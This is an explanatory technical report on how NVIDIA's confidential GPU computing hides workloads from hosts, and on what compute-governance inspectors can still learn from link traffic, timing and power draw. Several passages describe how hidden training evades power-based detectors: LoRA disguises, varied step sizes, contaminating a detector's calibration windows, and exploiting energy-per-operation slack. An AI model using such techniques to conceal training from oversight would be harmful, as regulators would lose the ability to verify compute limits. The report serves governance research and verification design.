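# Confidential GPU computing and the inspection of AI workloads

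## What is being hidden, and what would an inspector check?

Confidential GPU computing lets people run work on somebody else's graphics processing unit (GPU) without the machine's operators being able to read that work. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, built the first commercial version into its H100, and its later data-centre GPUs have it too. In confidential mode, programs, commands and data reach the GPU encrypted, and the machine's operating system cannot read most of the GPU's memory and control registers.

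People who work on AI governance want to be able to check what these same chips are computing, so that governments can enforce laws or treaties that limit the training of large AI models. One proposal is to put a small "admission processor" between the host machine and the AI chip, where it would examine each job and refuse any that broke the rules. But confidential mode encrypts the data that travels between the host and the chip, so the admission processor would receive ciphertext.

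### Who wants to see what

The customer submits the work and wants to keep the data, the code or the weights of a trained model private. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, an overview of the field, lists cloud customers' concerns: software bugs, other tenants, data-centre technicians, and subpoenas in the countries where the cloud company operates.

The host operator, usually a cloud company, runs the physical machine, its operating system and its hypervisor (the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones). The operator has to start, stop and bill for jobs, which it can do without reading a customer's model. Some operators may prefer to be unable to read it, because a court can't make them hand over data they can't decrypt.

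The chip vendor also keeps secrets. NVIDIA publishes only outlines of how the H100's confidential mode works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, the open parts of the driver and intercepted messages. Yet everyone else depends on NVIDIA, which signs the chip's internal software and vouches for the keys inside it.

The last party is the rule-setter, which could be a regulator, a treaty body, or a vendor or cloud company that sets its own conditions. It wants to learn something about the work, though perhaps very little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a model's training took less than some number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training size), without giving the exact figure. One organisation can hold two of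 these roles; for example, an AI company that owns its data centre is both customer and host operator.

### How a job reaches the GPU in ordinary mode

*What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, by Finn, follows a program that adds two lists of about a million numbers through the machine. The part of the program that runs on the GPU is called a kernel, which is different from an operating system's kernel. NVIDIA's driver, which is software on the host, turns the program's requests into hardware commands. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) describes the route those commands take. The route is as follows, with details added from Finn.

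1. The driver copies the kernel's machine code into GPU memory the first time the program uses it. The two lists of numbers go there as well.
2. It writes commands into a region of memory called the pushbuffer. The launch command carries a descriptor with the number of parallel threads (here 4,096 blocks of 256), the address of the code and the address of the kernel's arguments.
3. It adds an entry to a queue, giving the place where the new commands start and their length.
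4. It "rings the doorbell": it writes an identifier to a register on the GPU, to signal that there is new work.
5. The GPU fetches the queue entry and then the commands across PCIe, the link between the host and its attached devices, and passes them to its compute or copy engines.
6. The kernel runs on the data in GPU memory. When it finishes, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed address, and the host reads the result back.

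This sequence makes it harder to inspect workloads from the link. The launch command contains addresses, and the code at those addresses may have crossed the link much earlier. An inspector that read only the launch command would know that something was about to run on a million threads, but not what. To find out, it would also have to follow the earlier copies and record where each one went.

Access, however, is not an obstacle in ordinary mode. Gu and colleagues note that administrators on the host can freely read and change the GPU's registers and memory. Yan and colleagues captured complete command streams. They modified the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver so that a write to the doorbell went to ordinary memory and paused the program. They then traced the doorbell to the queue entry and from there to the commands, copied the commands, and only then forwarded the write to the GPU.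 They did this to study performance, but the same pause would suit an admission check, because the job is fully written out and the GPU has not yet been notified.

### What the customer checks before sending a secret

Confidential mode takes that access away from the host. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of a chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot read and whose software outsiders can verify. On recent AMD and Intel processors, this region can hold a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts each one's memory with its own temporary key, so the hypervisor and the administrators cannot read it. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, where the customer's program starts and from which it sends work to the GPU.

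A GPU needs plaintext inside it to compute on the data, so the customer has to trust the GPU, whereas a disk or a network card can handle data that stays encrypted. The trusted computing base, or trust boundary, is the set of hardware and software that could read or alter the work if it misbehaved. Here it includes the CPU, the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU with its firmware, but not the hypervisor, the host's operating system or the PCIe link.

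A signed report called an attestation lets a customer check that a remote machine is set up this way. To create the report, the hardware produces measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the software and settings it has loaded, and signs them with a key that the host cannot reach.

A hospital that wants to run a diagnostic model on patient scans might upload them in encrypted form and keep the decryption key. The CPU first attests to the virtual machine, and a checking program inside that machine then requests a report from the GPU. As Gu and colleagues describe the procedure, the program confirms that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA, checks with NVIDIA that none have been revoked, and verifies the signature on the report. It then compares the report's measurements, which fill 64 records, with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and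 firmware. The hospital sends its key over an encrypted channel only if every measurement matches, and the work then begins. NVIDIA describes the same order for its newer Blackwell GPUs, where a workload receives no secrets until the evidence from both the CPU and the GPU has passed.

The GPU's measurements cover things like firmware and configuration, but not the customer's kernels, which are loaded later. A rule-setter who read the hospital's report would learn that a genuine GPU was running in confidential mode with known firmware, but not whether it was analyzing scans or training a language model.

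### The flexHEG proposal

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed design for checking the work itself. The system, called flexHEG, has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors how the AI chip is used and checks that use against a set of rules. A secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip and protects them from physical tampering. The enclosure may only show that someone has opened it, or it may respond by wiping keys or permanently disabling the chip.

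Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be small and open-source, so that parties who distrust each other can each audit it, which nobody outside NVIDIA can do with a whole GPU. The processor would run its checks locally and issue a signed certificate that a rule had been met, without revealing the details of the work.

A processor that monitors an accelerator from outside the main data path may receive false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose a variant, the Interlock, in which a flexHEG component sits on that path and is the only way for data and instructions to enter the accelerator. The accelerator itself can then be a black box. The drawback is that an Interlock has to keep up with the speed of whichever path it guards. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs over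 NVLink (NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs) and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe.

For existing hardware, they favour rebuilding the network card as an Interlock, which would cover traffic between servers. In an ordinary server, though, commands from the local CPU reach the GPU over PCIe without passing through the network card, so the card would not be the only way in. An admission processor in the strict sense has to be on the PCIe path as well.

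The rules it might apply differ a good deal in how much of the work it would need to read.

- **Approved programs.** Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards. To enforce this, the processor has to establish that the code and weights on their way into the chip are the signed ones.
- **Limits on training size.** Here it needs a count of operations and a record of where each intermediate result came from, because a large training run spreads over thousands of chips.
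- **Permitted cluster configurations.** A rule might cap the number of chips that work together, or the bandwidth between a cluster and the outside world. The processor needs to know which devices are exchanging data and how much, but hardly anything about the content.
- **Licences and locations.** A chip might refuse to run without an unexpired licence, or outside an approved region. Neither check, in its simplest form, touches the customer's work at all.

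In Petrie and Aarne's design for the training-size rule, each Interlock keeps a log with a separate FLOP count for every chip that could have contributed to its data, and sends the log ahead of any results it passes on. The receiving Interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for the rest. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The log gives the correct total of 3,000, whereas a single running total would count the first chip's work twice and reach 5,000. For a million chips, the log would take up roughly 30 megabytes. A developer could still cheat by bringing in the results of an earlier run disguised as training data, so the Interlock would also hash any data entering from outside, and an auditor could later match the hashes against data already inspected.

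Judging what a program does is harder than counting. The guarantee processor could scan for patterns typical of forbidden work, but Petrie and Aarne expect false alarms, and a developer who knew the patterns could adjust a program until it passed. They also consider having developers declare each operation in advance. The processor would then recompute a random sample of the results to check the declarations. For this task, they would like the processor to match one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, and it would need the actual numbers that went into each calculation.

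### Where the encryption ends

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, including access to the accelerator's workload data, confidential communication, confidential storage and the absence of any backdoor for surveillance. These goals are compatible within flexHEG itself because data would travel between enclosures as ciphertext, and the Interlock would decrypt it inside the enclosure, check it and pass it to the chip. The guarantee processor could therefore read everything it needed without exposing the data to outsiders.

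In confidential mode, data is encrypted between the customer's virtual machine and the GPU, and only they hold the session keys. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, assumes an adversary who can monitor and manipulate the traffic between CPU and GPU. An admission processor on that link is in the same position as this adversary, so it cannot read the encrypted traffic, even if a regulator installed it and its code is open to audit. Newer chips extend the problem beyond PCIe. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists NVLink traffic between GPUs among the channels that confidential mode encrypts.

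The processor could still stop a job, but it has no basis for selecting which jobs to stop. Confidential mode does not guarantee that work will run, and anyone who controls the host can block it at any time.

An inspector also can't easily bypass the link by reading the GPU's memory directly. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne considered a plug-in device that would do this, but noted in a footnote that the then-current implementation of confidential computing blocked such access by third-party devices. They added that NVIDIA might have to change this anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across several machines. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cited the judgement of Heim and colleagues that detailed verification of workloads through trusted execution environments was "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though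 the techniques were getting closer.

An inspector with the customer's keys could read the work, but could also leak or alter it. Does an inspector have to join the customer's trust boundary in this way, or can it enforce any useful rules from outside?

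## How does confidential mode on an H100 or later GPU hide work from the host?

Most of what outsiders know about the mechanism comes from the H100. Gu and colleagues attached one to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, added logging to the open parts of NVIDIA's driver, and recorded what passed between the GPU and the virtual machine. They found that confidential mode combines encryption on the link between them with a hardware firewall inside the GPU. Neither protection helps unless the GPU is genuine and has started up properly, so the process begins at power-on.

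### Secure boot

The host operator switches on confidential mode with a command over PCIe or through the server's management controller. The setting takes effect when the GPU next resets. According to NVIDIA, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and internal state during the reset, then sets up a firewall against the host, and only then enables the PCIe connection.

An H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip and do none of the customer's computing. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. It checks and starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs the management software and later negotiates keys with the driver. The Secure Processor (SEC2) starts last. NVIDIA designed it for confidential mode, and it checks and decrypts incoming commands. Each of these processors runs only firmware that carries a valid NVIDIA signature.

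The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so it has to pass through unprotected memory, which the host can alter. The driver puts the firmware there and sends its address, hashes and signatures to the Foundation Security Processor. That processor copies the first part into the GPU and verifies its signature. The first part then copies in the main management software and verifies that too. A host that tampered with either part in memory could stop the GPU from starting, but could not get its own version to run.

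Outsiders still don't know exactly which processor does what. According to an NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but in NVIDIA's patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues point out that the answer doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trust boundary.

### Agreeing a secret in the open

The driver in the customer's virtual machine now opens a session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets one component authenticate another and agree on keys with it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, say the keys come from a Diffie-Hellman exchange.

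In the textbook version of that exchange, both sides know a number *g* and a large prime *p*. The driver picks a secret *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, and the GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each then raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, which gives both of them *g^(ab)* mod *p*. Someone who saw both messages would have to recover *a* or *b* to compute the same value, which is infeasible when the numbers are large enough. An admission processor could therefore record everything on the link from power-on without obtaining the key.

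The host might try to run separate key exchanges with the driver and the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt whatever passes between them. To do this, it would have to impersonate the GPU to the driver, which requires the unique private identity key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on each H100.

Attestation follows the same overall procedure for every customer and uses this identity key. The GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs the report with it. A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to the identity key and then to NVIDIA's root certificate. Most of the chain comes from the GPU or the driver, but the checking program substitutes its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver.

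The session opens before the report is checked, but programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, can't run until afterwards. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver accepts no work until either the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" bit. This is a kind of admission gate, but the customer controls it, and it concerns the state of the GPU rather than the content of the work.

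### The 44 session keys

The exchange produces one master secret, from which the driver and the GPU derive all their other keys. Gu and colleagues count 44 of these derived keys on an H100: 6 for the GSP, 6 for SEC2 and 4 for each of 8 copy engines. Copy engines move data in and out of GPU memory, and those on the H100 have built-in encryption hardware.

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
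|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management requests and replies, one key in each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers with the driver, one key in each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, one key for each of two types | 2 |
| SEC2 | Traffic from the CUDA driver, one key for encrypting and one for signing | 2 |
| SEC2 | Traffic from the kernel drivers, one for encrypting and one for signing | 2 |
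| SEC2 | Commands to erase memory, one for encrypting and one for signing | 2 |
| 8 copy engines | Bulk data: one key in each direction for the CUDA driver, and one in each direction for the kernel drivers | 32 |

The split between the CUDA driver and the kernel drivers follows the operating system's normal division of privileges. The CUDA driver runs in user mode, as part of the customer's program, while the kernel drivers run with the privileges of the virtual machine's operating system. A program that holds only user-mode keys can't decrypt the kernel drivers' traffic.

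SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it has no keys for outgoing messages. Its completion signals therefore travel unprotected and are among the traces the host can still see.

The GPU destroys all of these keys when it resets, and it wipes its memory before the next customer can use it.

### Protected memory and the register firewall

On an H100, the customer's decrypted code and data sit in the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt this memory because it is in the same package as the chip and NVIDIA considers it safe from everyday physical attack tools. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, does encrypt the traffic between the GPU and its memory.

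Two rules stop data from leaking out of protected memory. Once a compute engine has accessed protected memory, any attempt to access other memory causes a fault. Copy engines can write outside protected memory, but their hardware encrypts whatever they write there. A malicious or faulty kernel therefore can't simply write the customer's data where the host could read it.

The host normally accesses a GPU through base address registers (BARs), which map parts of the device to ordinary memory addresses. In confidential mode, the GPU's firewall blocks the BAR that maps protected memory. It also restricts BAR0, the 16-megabyte window onto the GPU's control registers, but leaves some registers open so the host can still manage the device.

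Gu and colleagues measured the restriction by reading all of BAR0 four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78% figure somewhat overstates the firewall's effect, because most of those fields returned nothing useful to the host in ordinary mode either. The number of fields that return a real value is a better measure, and it fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of the remaining fields are for. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain them and why the host needs them.

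Confidential mode also disables the debugging port that engineers use to examine chips, and it limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. It turns off performance counters, which record how busy parts of the chip are, because they could reveal what a program was doing. NVIDIA provides a developer mode that turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

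### The staging buffer

The CPU blocks devices from the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, and the GPU blocks the CPU from its own protected memory. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore exchange data through a staging buffer in shared memory, which the host can also read.

To load a model's weights, the driver encrypts them inside the virtual machine and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into protected memory. Results take the reverse path. The host can copy the buffer at any time, but it gets only ciphertext.

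The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It takes the key and a 96-bit number called an initialization vector (IV), generates a stream of random-looking bits from them, and combines this stream with the plaintext by exclusive-or (XOR):

*ciphertext = plaintext* XOR *stream(key, IV)*

It also computes an authentication tag, which is a short check value that nobody can produce without the key.

The IV must never repeat under the same key. If it did, two messages would be encrypted with the same stream, and XORing their ciphertexts would cancel the stream and leave the XOR of the two plaintexts, from which an attacker could often recover both. The driver and the GPU avoid repeating an IV by using a counter that goes up after each message. According to NVIDIA's release notes, transfers fail once the IVs run out, so long-running jobs need new keys from time to time. In August 2025, NVIDIA did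 not yet support changing keys during a session on Blackwell GPUs.

The counter also prevents replay. The receiver keeps its own count and ignores any IV that comes with the message. If the host records message 7 and sends it again when the GPU's count is at 8, the GPU checks it against IV 8, the tag doesn't match, and decryption fails. Decryption also fails if the host deletes or reorders messages.

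This causes two problems for an admission processor, besides preventing it from reading the traffic. The same kernel produces different ciphertext each time the customer sends it, so the processor can't check the traffic against a list of approved programs in encrypted form. It also can't edit a job, for example by removing a forbidden kernel, because the missing message would make the count wrong for every later message on that channel.

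### How an encrypted command reaches the GPU

Commands are harder to protect than bulk data. In ordinary mode, the GPU follows a queue entry to a block of commands in memory and executes them. If those commands are encrypted, the GPU must first get other commands that specify how to decrypt them.

Gu and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA handles this in the unified virtual memory driver, an open-source kernel driver that moves data between CPU and GPU memory and tracks where it is. The driver first sends SEC2 some plaintext commands signed with an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key. SEC2 runs the commands only if it computes the same value. These commands are standard set-up steps and contain no secrets. The host can read them but can't change them without detection.

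The signed commands create 16 pairs of channels. Each channel is a queue with its own pointers. One channel in each pair, the work launch channel, decrypts jobs and starts them. The other channel resets it after each job. Both channels' queues and pointers are in protected memory, where the host can't read them.

The launch channel alternates between two blocks of commands. The "decrypt" block never changes, and the signed set-up commands put it in place. The "run" block is new for every job. When the driver wants, say, to update the GPU's record of where some data is stored, the sequence goes like this:

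1. The driver writes the commands for the update in the virtual machine's private memory.
2. It picks one of the 16 launch channels, encrypts the commands with the key for that channel's copy engine, and puts the result in the staging buffer.
3. It prepares a run block with the details of this job, encrypts it, and puts it in the staging buffer too.
4. On the GPU, the launch channel executes its decrypt block, which fetches the run block and decrypts it into protected memory.
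5. The run block executes. It fetches and decrypts the update commands, creates a queue entry for them in protected memory, and starts them on another copy engine.
6. That copy engine carries out the update and writes an encrypted completion signal to the staging buffer, where the driver reads and decrypts it.
7. The partner channel moves the launch channel forward two places, past the run block, so that it is ready to begin the next job with its decrypt block.

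In ordinary mode, Yan and colleagues could pause a job at the doorbell and follow the queue entry to the commands. That method fails in confidential mode because the queue entry is in protected memory and the host holds the commands only as ciphertext. The only queue still in plaintext is for SEC2's set-up commands, and it contains nothing about the customer's work.

### Does the customer's own code take the same route?

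A kernel driver uses the sequence above for housekeeping. The customer's GPU kernels go through the CUDA driver, which is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could only observe it from outside. They wrote a small program that allocated GPU memory, copied data in and launched a kernel. They then replaced OpenSSL, the standard encryption library that the CUDA driver calls, with a version that logged each use.

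The log showed the CUDA driver working with two sets of user-mode keys, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines. This is good evidence that CUDA traffic has its own encrypted paths to both, but it doesn't show which key protects which part of a launch.

Gu and colleagues offer what they call "reasoned speculation" about the rest. Data and kernel code are large, so they probably go through the copy engines. The kernel's arguments and launch descriptor are small, and the driver probably encrypts them for SEC2 or a similar engine to fetch and decrypt. The command queues must either be in protected memory or cross the link encrypted, perhaps with launch channels like those of the memory driver. Their table of security findings lists both the confidentiality and the integrity of the CUDA path as unknown.

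NVIDIA was more definite when it released the feature, writing that "all command buffers and CUDA kernels" cross the PCIe link encrypted and signed. This agrees with the speculation, and NVIDIA is in a position to know, but it gave no mechanism that an outsider could check. "All" is also too strong, because Gu and colleagues observed that the commands that set up SEC2 and those that erase memory cross the link signed but unencrypted. Neither type carries the customer's code or data.

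A newer post, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, lists "secure work submission" as one of the two main sources of delay in confidential mode on Blackwell, because encryption slows every kernel launch. This suggests that launches are encrypted when they cross the PCIe link, so an admission processor on the link probably can't read the customer's kernels or launch commands, though the exact route they take is uncertain.

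### From one GPU to a whole rack

On the first H100 release, a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. Whether that traffic is also encrypted depends on the GPU generation.

| Hardware | GPUs in one protected environment | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | None |
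| H100 and H200, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Not encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | 1 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | None |
| HGX B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 (a full rack) | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one virtual machine. It encrypts data sent over PCIe but leaves data sent over NVLink in plaintext for speed. An inspector with access to the NVLink connections could in principle read what the GPUs send each other, such as the intermediate results of a training run.

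Blackwell closes that gap with NVLink encryption hardware that works at close to the full speed of the link, according to a reply in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The software took longer. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted eight-GPU operation in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still listed a limit of one GPU per virtual machine, which NVIDIA called temporary. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s were working with NVLink encryption under driver version 590, and NVIDIA now lists the feature for both the B200 and the B300.

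Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected environment to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 model encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink network that joins them. A version of NVLink also connects each CPU to its GPUs. A processor on a PCIe link would therefore not be on the main path between them, even if it could decrypt the data passing through it.

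TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, a report on NVIDIA's November 2026 results, says that NVIDIA has begun shipping these racks and that they are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. It is much less clear how many customers run them in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page says that Rubin supports the mode, but the hardware table in *Supported Platforms*, NVIDIA's guide to deploying confidential containers, lists only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

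### Encrypting the PCIe link itself

Staging buffers require the driver to encrypt everything in software and make an extra copy. The driver's programmers also have to decide which data needs protection, and can miss some. The PCIe standard now offers an alternative with two parts. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets in hardware as they leave one device and decrypts them as they enter another. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a virtual machine comes to trust a device.

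With TDISP, a trusted component on the CPU side, such as Intel's TDX module, uses SPDM to contact a security manager inside the GPU. This component checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, without the staging buffer. The GPU's packets carry a marker, the T bit, that identifies them as trusted, and the CPU restricts them to that virtual machine's memory.

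For an inspector on the link, much depends on where the encryption ends, and IDE allows two arrangements.

A **link stream** protects a single physical connection. If a switch sits between the CPU and the GPU, the CPU encrypts packets for the switch, which decrypts them, determines their destination, and re-encrypts them for the GPU. Because the switch handles plaintext, an admission processor built as a switch could read everything if the customer were willing to trust it.

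A **selective stream** runs between two endpoints, in this case the CPU's PCIe port and the GPU. Switches along the way read each packet's header to find its destination and forward the contents without decrypting them. Only the two endpoints have the keys, so an admission processor built as a switch would see roughly what it sees today, which is each packet's destination and size, plus ciphertext.

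NVIDIA's design appears to use selective streams. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any switch between the CPU and the GPU has to support "IDE flow through", the ability to forward encrypted packets without decrypting them. Selective streams are the natural choice for confidential computing, since a customer who distrusts the host has no reason to trust a switch in the host's machine.

Link encryption needs support from the CPU, the GPU, the firmware, the driver and the operating system, and no published source shows all of these working together. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell in one passage and as a future feature in another. According to the notes for driver 590, cited in the newest version of Gu and colleagues' paper, from 2026, both Hopper and Blackwell still used only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device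 authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow in later versions. NVIDIA tested the more recent driver 595 on Linux 6.17 and 6.8, which predate that support, and its account of the tests mentions neither IDE nor TDISP. An inspector should therefore still expect a staging buffer containing AES-GCM ciphertext on the Hopper and Blackwell servers available to rent in late 2026.

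## What can an inspector learn without the customer's keys?

An admission processor without the session keys receives AES-GCM ciphertext, which reveals nothing about what a program does. If the driver encrypts two programs of the same length, one permitted and one forbidden, no practical test can distinguish them, so any content rule would accept both about equally often. If the lengths differ, the customer can pad the shorter program. The authentication tag doesn't help, because checking it requires the same key.

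The processor still controls the link. It can block, delay, count and measure messages, and keep copies of them. That is enough to enforce a licence's expiry date, a limit on hours of use, or a cap on the bandwidth between a cluster and the outside world. To learn anything about the work itself, the inspector needs physical signals from the machine, proofs from the customer, or a record that the customer has to open later.

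### Sizes, timings and headers

AES-GCM doesn't hide the length of the data it encrypts. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, crosses the link to the GPU as about 16 gigabytes of ciphertext. Traffic from the GPU also helps reveal the type of workload, since a chatbot returns small amounts of text while a training run periodically saves a full copy of the model. A customer who wanted to mislead the inspector could add padding and dummy transfers, though these would slow the workload somewhat.

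Gu and colleagues found that an H100 exposes a little more than this. The driver encrypts its management requests to the GPU System Processor, but the headers of the request queues stay in plaintext. The host can therefore see when each request arrives and how many queue slots it fills, and it can often infer the type of a request that fills more than one slot. They also timed all 4,394 memory transfers that went through this processor during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so timing roughly indicates size.

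These traces come from housekeeping operations, and nobody has shown that they identify a customer's kernel. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA as security weaknesses and recommended encrypting the headers and disguising the timings. NVIDIA has good reason to fix these weaknesses, so a rule-setter who relies on the traces may lose them.

### Recognizing training from power draw

Power draw is harder to disguise. Training repeats a cycle of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that works out how to improve it, and an optimizer update that changes the weights. Inference, or using a finished model, needs only the forward pass. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether an outsider can detect the difference.

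In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. They sampled these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

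Confidential mode undermines this method, because the driver that supplies the readings runs inside the customer's virtual machine. A dishonest customer could replay readings recorded during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on trustworthy readings and call for a tamper-resistant way to read the counters and a signed channel to deliver the readings.

An external sensor can measure a GPU's power draw without the customer's keys. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. The best clue was the optimizer update,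 during which power dips briefly because memory speed limits that step.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a detector that had learned only from the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%. An extra rule that checked for the power dip raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

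Both classifiers need examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This is the closest that outside signals have come to an "approved programs" rule. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter model. On single five-second windows, the false-positive rate was 0.6% for text generation and 0.1% for an idle GPU. A monitor that required several suspicious windows before raising an alarm detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

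The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which the inspected party can tamper with. Kimpson's detector set its alarm threshold from 340 windows of permitted work. Adding 18 windows of training raised the threshold so far that the detector completely missed one form of hidden training. It still raised no alarms on permitted work and flagged undisguised training, so a routine test would not have revealed the failure.

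A sensor can also sit much further from the chips and measure the power draw of the whole data centre. This rises and falls during a large training run because the GPUs compute and then exchange results about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their strongest disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, and in small-scale tests the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. All of the power data was simulated, and other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

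An admission processor couldn't use these methods to turn a job away beforehand, because a job has no power signature until it runs. It could only cut off the link when an alarm sounds. False alarms are also a bigger problem in large clusters. If Kimpson's rate of one in 8.8 hours held for every chip in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the inspector would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. It makes more sense to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate than to stop the work.

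The sensor itself is a privacy risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to recover models' architecture and weights and to reconstruct users' text. Their detector worked almost as well when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a rule-setter could probably use a slower sensor that reveals less.

### Which rules could outside signals support?

Every operation uses energy, so power measurements could help an inspector check limits on training size, but the energy per operation varies a lot. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could miss. They assumed that the operator does the work it declares and secretly does more.

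Let *h* be the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending largely on the numbers involved. The operator can run the declared work at the cheap end of this range while the verifier has to allow for the expensive end. The difference pays for hidden 8-bit operations, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds enough energy for another 0.26 of its capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over, when the chip can do 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit rate. As a fraction of the chip's declared capacity, the hidden work is therefore at most the smaller of:

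- *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26, the limit set by energy
- 2 × (1 − *h*), the limit set by time

The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. The meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format. This is a cautious upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed an actual schedule that hid at least 41%. They could bring the bound down to 5.9% with further restrictions, including having the verifier re-run the declared work, but a customer who wants confidentiality is unlikely to hand that work over.

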